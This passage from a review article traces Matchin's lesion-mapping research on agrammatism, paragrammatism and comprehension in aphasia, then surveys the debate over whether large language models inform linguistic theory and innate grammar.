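| Understanding single words | 218 | inferior angular gyrus | inferior frontal gyrus | p < 0.001 |
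| Naming animals | 92 | inferior angular gyrus | inferior frontal gyrus | p = 0.024 |

The first result supports one of the model's central claims, that understanding complex sentences depends more on the posterior temporal lobe than on Broca's area. It is also hard to reconcile with Fedorenko's view that the whole language network handles words and syntax in much the same way. The evidence for the frontal lobe was weaker. In the abstract, the researchers list agrammatism among the effects that separate the regions, but neither comparison was significant. The damage most strongly associated with agrammatism lay in the posterior middle frontal gyrus, just above the region they had chosen, and they suggested this as the reason.

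### Wernicke's area and progressive aphasia

The model's other region overlaps with Wernicke's area, which neurologists have linked to comprehension since the nineteenth century. Marsel Mesulam and colleagues challenged that link in 2015 with a study of 72 people with primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative condition that gradually destroys language. Poor word comprehension was associated with shrinkage at the front of the temporal lobe, and poor sentence comprehension with shrinkage in the frontal and inferior parietal lobes. Wernicke's area seemed to matter little for either.

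Mesulam still had to explain why strokes in Wernicke's area impair comprehension, and proposed a "double disconnection". In this account, the stroke also cuts fibres that pass through the area, disconnecting the front of the temporal lobe (needed for words) and the frontal lobe (needed for sentences) from the rest of the network. If this is right, lesion mapping would wrongly implicate Wernicke's area, and therefore the posterior temporal region in Matchin's model.

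In *The Wernicke conundrum revisited*, a 2021 preprint of a paper that *Brain* published in 2022, Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues tested the proposal in overlapping groups drawn from 218 stroke survivors. They mapped lesions and used diffusion imaging, which traces white matter, to estimate the strength of 351 connections between regions of the left hemisphere. If Mesulam was right, poor sentence comprehension should be associated with lost connections to the frontal lobe.

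Damage to the same middle and posterior parts of the temporal lobe was associated with poor understanding of words (180 people) and of complex sentences (130 people). The two abilities also tended to decline together, whereas Mesulam had found no correlation between them. Poor sentence comprehension was associated with lost connections within the temporal lobe and between it and the parietal and occipital lobes, but not with lost connections between the temporal and frontal lobes. The method could detect frontal-temporal connections, since many were associated with difficulty repeating sentences. Connections to the front of the temporal lobe mattered for both words and sentences, which gives some support to Mesulam's view of that region.

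The lesion maps are stronger evidence than the connection maps. The main connection analysis did not control for lesion volume. When the researchers added this control, only four lost connections were still associated with sentence comprehension, and none with repetition. They argued that it was unclear whether connection analyses need this control. But if they do, the absence of frontal connections from the results may only mean that the method was not sensitive enough.

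*Brain* also published an objection, *The Wernicke conundrum is misinterpreted*, and Matchin's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2022 reply by him and the same co-authors.

### Speaking and understanding

Matchin's model links poor comprehension to paragrammatism, whereas researchers in the 1970s had linked it to agrammatism. In *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia*, he and his colleagues compared the 53 people classified in 2020 on two comprehension tests, one using complex sentences and one using commands such as "point to the comb with the pen". They analysed each test with and without a control for simpler comprehension.

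After the researchers adjusted for lesion volume, agrammatic speakers did no worse than the others in any analysis, while paragrammatic speakers did significantly worse in two of the four. In the larger groups of 130 and 218 people, damage to the temporal regions associated with paragrammatic speech predicted poor comprehension in all four analyses (p < 0.001 each time). Damage to the frontal regions associated with agrammatic speech did not predict it in any of them.

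The study also offers an explanation for the findings of the 1970s. Seven agrammatic speakers did worse on complex sentences than on simple ones, as the classic patients had. All seven had frontal damage, but their lesions also overlapped in the posterior superior temporal lobe. Earlier researchers, who often studied a few patients without detailed scans, could easily have blamed the frontal damage for a problem caused by the temporal damage.

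The evidence linking the two kinds of symptom is weaker than the evidence linking comprehension to the temporal lobe. Only 42 of the 53 people had taken the test of complex sentences, and 11 of those 42 were agrammatic. When the researchers also allowed for age, education and overall severity of aphasia, none of the differences between groups remained significant after correction.

Some other groups find that frontal damage affects comprehension. Adezati, Thye and colleagues (2022), in *Lesion correlates of auditory sentence comprehension deficits in post-stroke aphasia*, used the Token Test, in which people follow spoken commands about coloured shapes. Low scores were associated with damage to the posterior superior temporal lobe and to the pars triangularis, which Matchin and Hickok consider unnecessary for most comprehension. Memory load may explain the pars triangularis finding, because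 the commands become long. But Matchin's test used similar commands, and his uncorrected map for them also included the inferior frontal gyrus once he controlled for single-word comprehension.

In a systematic review, *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia*, Beber, Bontempi and colleagues (2024) found that both frontal and temporoparietal regions were involved in processing word endings and in working out who did what to whom. Frontal regions were more closely tied to word endings, and temporoparietal regions to who did what to whom. This fits the model's division of functions between the regions, but not a strict version in which each region has only one of the two functions.

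### Coding each utterance

Because agreement on paragrammatism was poor, the group stopped judging whole speakers and classified each utterance instead. *An objective coding scheme for grammatical production deficits in aphasia* (Fahey, Yeaton and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on Bock and Levelt's theory of speaking. Hierarchical errors arise when the speaker chooses words and their roles, and include missing phrases and words in roles they cannot fill. Linearization errors arise when the speaker orders the words and endings, as in "And he meet the prince at party". A single missing ending, as in "the boy walk", could come from either stage, so the scheme puts it in a separate category.

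They coded Cinderella stories from 88 people with aphasia and 53 healthy people of similar age, then had a computer group the speakers by their mix of errors, without using their earlier classifications. One of the ten resulting groups made many linearization errors and few hierarchical ones, and the 2020 raters had called most of its members agrammatic. In another group, hierarchical errors dominated and "paragrammatic" was the most common earlier label, but people with that label were spread over nine of the ten groups. Agrammatism therefore looks like a fairly coherent pattern, while paragrammatism may cover several different problems.

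The scheme is also less objective than its title suggests. Two other raters, including Matchin, chose the same code as the original pair for 69% of utterances (kappa = 0.445). They disagreed most about whether an utterance contained a hierarchical error or was grammatical. To identify such an error, a rater must guess what the speaker meant to say, and a badly garbled sentence may allow several reasonable guesses.

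### Broca's area disappears from the map

In *Distinct Patterns of Syntactic Errors Doubly Dissociate in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia* (2026), Yeaton, Fahey and colleagues used the codes to map lesions in 79 people, 51 of whom had been in the 2020 study. On average, 27% of a person's utterances contained a hierarchical error and 15% a linearization error. The researchers controlled for lesion volume, sound and meaning errors, the number of utterances, and fluency and naming scores.

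Hierarchical errors were associated with damage around the middle temporal gyrus and superior temporal sulcus, and in the medial parietal lobe. Linearization errors were associated with frontal damage, and the two lesion maps did not meaningfully overlap. A statistical model with a separate lesion site for each kind of error predicted errors much better than one with a shared site. Yeaton and colleagues argue that if syntax were spread evenly through the language network, damage anywhere in it should produce the same pattern of errors. They acknowledge that a network with specialised parts could still account for the results.

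Fedorenko and others suggest instead that people with agrammatic speech may drop the less informative words because speaking takes them so much effort. Yeaton and colleagues accept that this could be true of some speakers, but it does not explain paragrammatic errors, which make sentences neither shorter nor more informative.

The frontal damage lay in the middle frontal gyrus, above Broca's area, and in the pars orbitalis, in front of it, not where the 2020 model had predicted. Neither the pars triangularis nor the pars opercularis was implicated. One possible reason is that the researchers controlled for fluency. The fluency scale reflects grammatical quality as well as the amount of speech, as noted in the 2020 study, so controlling for it may remove some of the agrammatism they wanted to map. Yeaton and colleagues also found that low fluency scores were associated with damage to the rear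 of the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of Broca's area. Another reason they suggest is that people retelling a story can avoid complex sentences, which might need Broca's area for working memory.

These explanations may account for part of the result, but earlier studies that did not use the fluency scale also implicated the middle frontal gyrus. In the Wernicke study, its posterior part was the only region significantly associated with agrammatism. In the 2023 study of speaking and understanding, it had a stronger association than either part of Broca's area. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a frontal region contributes to word order and endings, but poor evidence that this region is the pars triangularis.

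Yeaton and colleagues share Hickok's view that the posterior middle frontal gyrus plans rhythm and intonation, and suggest that this plan provides a frame for ordering words and endings. They assign the sequencing of speech to Broca's area. They also suggest that one of the two sites linked to hierarchical errors might build the structure and the other might pass it to the frontal lobe. If so, people who make these errors should have posterior temporal damage if they also understand sentences poorly, and inferior parietal damage if they understand them well. The researchers could not check this because not all 79 participants had taken full comprehension tests.

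## From generative grammar to large language models, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, while Matchin was still working on sign language in San Diego, he heard the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio give a keynote lecture at the annual meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language. Bengio was a leading figure in deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from very large amounts of data. Matchin expected him to say that such networks had proved Chomsky wrong about innate knowledge. In *Abstractness, innateness, and modality-independence of language*, Matchin wrote that he "nearly fell out of [his] seat" when Bengio instead made a poverty of the stimulus argument for innate knowledge.

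### Bengio's lecture and innate knowledge

The poverty of the stimulus argument is central to generative grammar and has four steps:

1. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars.
2. Children still settle on the right one, and they never make certain errors that a wrong one would produce.
3. Something other than the sentences must therefore guide them.
4. That guidance is innate.

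Matchin's example was "Who did you see Mary and?" English speakers know without being taught that this question is impossible. Generative linguists infer that a principle of grammar was in place before learning began, and they call the whole inborn capacity Universal Grammar.

Bengio pointed out that a network can name an animal in a picture correctly, then give a wildly wrong answer after a change to the image that people cannot see. Children do not make such mistakes, although they learn from far less data. Bengio concluded that data was not the problem and recommended building in some knowledge to guide the network towards the right generalisations.

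The two arguments have the same form, but Bengio's evidence shows only that the networks of 2017 lacked something children have, not that every network without innate grammar would lack it. Errors with pictures are not evidence about grammar, and what the networks lacked might have been a better general method of learning. Matchin defined Universal Grammar broadly enough to allow for this, as whatever in the genes lets people, but not kittens or rocks, acquire a language. Hardly anyone would dispute that such a thing exists, and he conceded that the claim becomes interesting only in its details. He also noted that Bengio and Chomsky both wanted to assume as little innate knowledge specific to language as possible.

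### Hierarchy and the data gap after 2017

Matchin compared Bengio's point to the observation that children never form rules based on word order where the language uses structure. He cited a 2011 article by Robert Berwick and colleagues, who also doubted that the neural networks of the time could ever do much better than a program that predicts each word from the one before it. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reviews the later evidence against this prediction.

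One test uses sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. Researchers give a network the start of the sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". GPT-2, a language model from 2019, almost always preferred the correct verb. People who have to produce the verb themselves get it right 85% of the time. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar, so a network can learn at least some hierarchical dependencies from text alone.

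The difference in data is harder to dismiss. In *Not-so-strange love* (2026), one of the commentaries printed with the article, R. Thomas McCoy points out that networks perform less well when trained on about as much language as a child hears. He also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues first trained a network on many artificial languages that all obeyed one generative theory of syllables. The network then learned the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. Bengio had recommended a similar approach. The experiment shows that an inborn bias could make up for scarce data, but not that children have this particular bias.

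Word counts may also understate the quality of children's data. In *Rich data drive generalization*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) of Google DeepMind cites a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in a standard training collection. In a simple word count, the copies would equal almost a year of a child's experience. Lampinen also describes artificial agents that learned language by acting in a three-dimensional world. They understood new combinations of words much better than agents that learned the same tasks from flat images. Part of the gap that Bengio attributed to innate knowledge may therefore come from the variety of what children see, hear and do.

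More varied data cannot explain structure that was never in the data. *Beyond the data gap*, by Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman (2026), cites deaf children who grow up without a sign language and invent gesture systems with more grammar than their families' gestures. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, successive groups of pupils turned such gestures into a full language. Matchin also values this kind of evidence. At a conference in September 2025, he praised a lecture on emerging sign languages as a rare chance to study how new languages arise. These gesture systems and new languages are better evidence for an inborn contribution than errors with pictures, although the need to communicate and the structure of human thought might supply part of that contribution.

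### The warning from Kraków

In 2018 Matchin took part in a roundtable at SinFonIJA, a linguistics conference in Kraków, and wrote two reports on it for Hornstein's blog. He believed linguistics was losing touch with the rest of cognitive science. Linguists rarely explained to him why a neuroscientist should care about their analysis of a particular construction in a particular language. Another speaker, Cedric Boeckx, wanted linguists to give up such descriptive work and return to biological questions. Matchin thought this went too far. He added that neuroscientists had the same weakness, since it is easier to follow up someone else's brain-imaging study than to think about what the brain does.

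His remedy was a model of real-time processing, which he had tried to supply with treelets in 2016. Tobias Scheer objected that linguists still had too much to do on the theory of competence. Matchin called this perhaps the best argument against his proposal, but answered that they could start with simple active and passive sentences. He thought the work might also help the theory of competence. Colin Phillips, for example, had explained why linguists' tests for whether a group of words forms a phrase sometimes conflict. He assumed that people build sentences from left to right, so a phrase can exist at one moment and be gone the next.

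Ian Roberts pointed out that linguists could, in principle, carry on without biology. The reply alarmed Matchin, who compared the field to a country under threat of invasion and wrote that "the orcs are here". Funding for the humanities was falling in the United States, and young linguists were struggling to find jobs. Linguists were responding, he wrote, by moving towards subjects with superficial appeal to other fields and towards training for outside jobs, such as computational modelling. He accepted that this might help people find work but feared that it "essentially hastens the abandonment of the core questions" of what the language faculty consists of, how children acquire it, how the brain implements it and how it evolved.

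His fear has proved only partly justified. Computational modelling has grown greatly, but some of it addresses one of his core questions by testing what a network can learn without innate grammar. Futrell and Mahowald share his worry that linguistics will isolate itself, but they propose working with language models, whereas Matchin proposed connecting generative grammar to the brain.

### Matchin's remarks on language models

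Matchin (2025) commented on their article on Bluesky in September 2025, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* was inviting proposals for commentaries. He called the article provocative and more interesting than most writing on the subject, and urged others to respond. His own opinion was that "while there is utility to LMs, the scientific insights are greatly overstated", but he did not say what the models were useful for or which insights he meant. In October he shared an advertisement for research positions on poetic language and described them as refreshing after so much "(boring!)" AI and computational work.

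On 5 November he was a commentator at the online Neuroscience & Philosophy Salon, where Elliot Murphy gave a lecture on syntax in the brain and spent part of it criticising research on language models. Matchin shared the recording with his followers without comment. Murphy later set out his criticisms with three other linguists in *Machine yearning* (Murphy, Morosi and colleagues, 2026). Matchin did not co-write it, so its arguments cannot be taken as his.

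Matchin's known position on large language models is a brief judgement without a supporting argument. In his 2017 conference report, he was puzzled that colleagues cared so much about collecting data and so little about theory, which he equated with "understanding the world". He also held that a theory need only be right enough to guide later research. He was writing about neuroscience, but by that standard a language model would have to improve our understanding of language as well as produce it.

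### Theories, model systems or tools

The Berkeley psychologist Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, that the models already meet this standard. He says they contain genuine theories of language, with representations of both syntax and meaning, and that their success undermines almost every strong claim that language is innate.

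Katzir (2023) rejected this claim in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, but welcomed the use of methods from cognitive science to study the models. Müller (2025) concluded in *Large Language Models* that the models are not linguistic theories at all.

Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They describe language models as model systems, which researchers can study to learn about something less accessible. They also describe them as a proof of concept for theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and develops through use. They do not think the models replace linguistic theory, because a network that produces good English does not explain why human languages are the way they are.

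Nobody can infer a grammar directly from a language model's probabilities. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Researchers have to separate a model's knowledge of grammar from everything else that affects its output, as Matchin had to do with brain scans.

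A good model of English sentences competes with Chomsky's theory only if both are models of the same thing. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of language. But a network could reproduce a speaker's sentences without sharing the mental system that Chomsky's theory describes.

### Objections based on what models get wrong

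The failures that many critics of language models point to soon become out of date. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked three models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. A year later Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments of grammaticality matched the accepted norms better than people's did. Gary Lupyan (2026) cites the later result in *Large language models have learned to use language*. He also dismisses the complaint, from an earlier paper by Murphy, that ChatGPT could not draw the syntactic tree of a complicated sentence, noting that his five-year-old cannot do so either but speaks perfectly well.

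*Machine yearning* adds newer failures, including some models' acceptance of "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical. This mistake is evidence that those models had not mastered syntax, but not that later models will also fail to.

Islands, the clauses that nothing can move out of, provide a more systematic test. Linguists treat them as evidence for innate bias because the same restriction applies to questions and to many different-looking constructions. Language models follow this restriction in some questions, though less reliably than people do. Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt's *LLMs are not children* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on sentences such as "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model then followed the restriction in that construction but stopped following it in sentences like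 "Syntax is easy to ignore", so it had apparently not learned one general restriction. A larger model might, but if it needed far more data than a child, the poverty of the stimulus argument would keep much of its force.

Another test uses "impossible" languages, which are invented languages with rules that no human language has, such as placing a word by counting positions. Kallini and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learned English more efficiently than such languages, and Futrell and Mahowald take this as evidence that the models share some human preferences. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply that models often learn impossible languages just as well, and that the difficult ones are just more complex or random. Both sides cite the same 2025 study by Yang and colleagues. Kallini and her co-author Christopher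 Potts say it supports the 2024 result, while Murphy and his co-authors stress that GPT-2's scores did not separate real word orders from invented ones. It is not yet clear whether models have more difficulty learning humanly impossible languages.

### Objections that would apply to a perfect model

Collins (2024), in *The simple reason LLMs are not scientific models*, argues that a language model's internal representations are arbitrary, however well it performs. Neural networks can approximate any mathematical function by adding up many generic ones, much as a Fourier series adds up waves. A sum of waves can trace the outline of a mountain even though waves did not form the mountain.

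Futrell and Mahowald compare this type of argument to a complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy could use to fit any planet's path. They answer that real networks learn some languages more easily than others. If so, researchers can study which ones, and Collins's conclusion is too strong. But these differences would help to explain human language only if people also learned the same languages more easily.

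McCoy's experiment with syllables creates a further difficulty for Piantadosi. A network can carry a generative theory as well as a usage-based one, so its success does not by itself favour either. Someone has to find out what the network is doing. Raphaël Millière (2026), in *Keeping it real*, explains how this can work for agreement:

1. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "store the number of the subject and match the verb to it".
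2. The model reads one sentence with a singular subject and another with a plural subject.
3. The researcher copies part of the model's internal activity from the second sentence into the first.
4. If that part stores the number of the subject, the verb should switch from singular to plural, and should do so across many sentences.

This method tests causes inside the model, somewhat as lesion studies do in the brain. It can explain how the model works, but determining whether people use the same algorithm requires separate evidence from people.

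In *Are Language Models Models?*, Philip Resnik (2026), a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, applies the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr proposed to study any information-processing system. Resnik argues that language models are clearly not models of the brain's physical machinery. He finds little reason to think that they share the brain's algorithms, and sees problems with treating them as a theory of what the brain computes. He concludes that they are good tools but that calling them cognitive models "overstates the case", which is close to Matchin's sentence on Bluesky. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, go further and call the models "useless for linguistics". This contradicts Matchin, who acknowledges their "utility".

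Some neuroscientists question the demand for explicit rules. A language model represents each word in context as a point in a space with many dimensions. Nastase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that this space can capture the patterns of language without such rules. They think systems of this kind call for unfamiliar forms of explanation. Murphy and his co-authors reply that many reported similarities between models and brain activity come from confounds such as the rate at which words arrive. They also cite a 2025 fMRI study in which models with explicit syntactic relations predicted brain responses better than language models did.

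Colin Phillips, whose work Matchin recommended to linguists in 2018, does not think that language models provide the account of real-time processing Matchin wanted then, even though they take in words in order, as listeners do. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) argue that explaining how people predict upcoming words takes more than a model's probabilities. A probability can indicate how unexpected a word is, but not the steps by which a listener fits it into the sentence. They recall that psycholinguists in the 1960s similarly hoped to explain a sentence's difficulty by the number of syntactic transformations in it.
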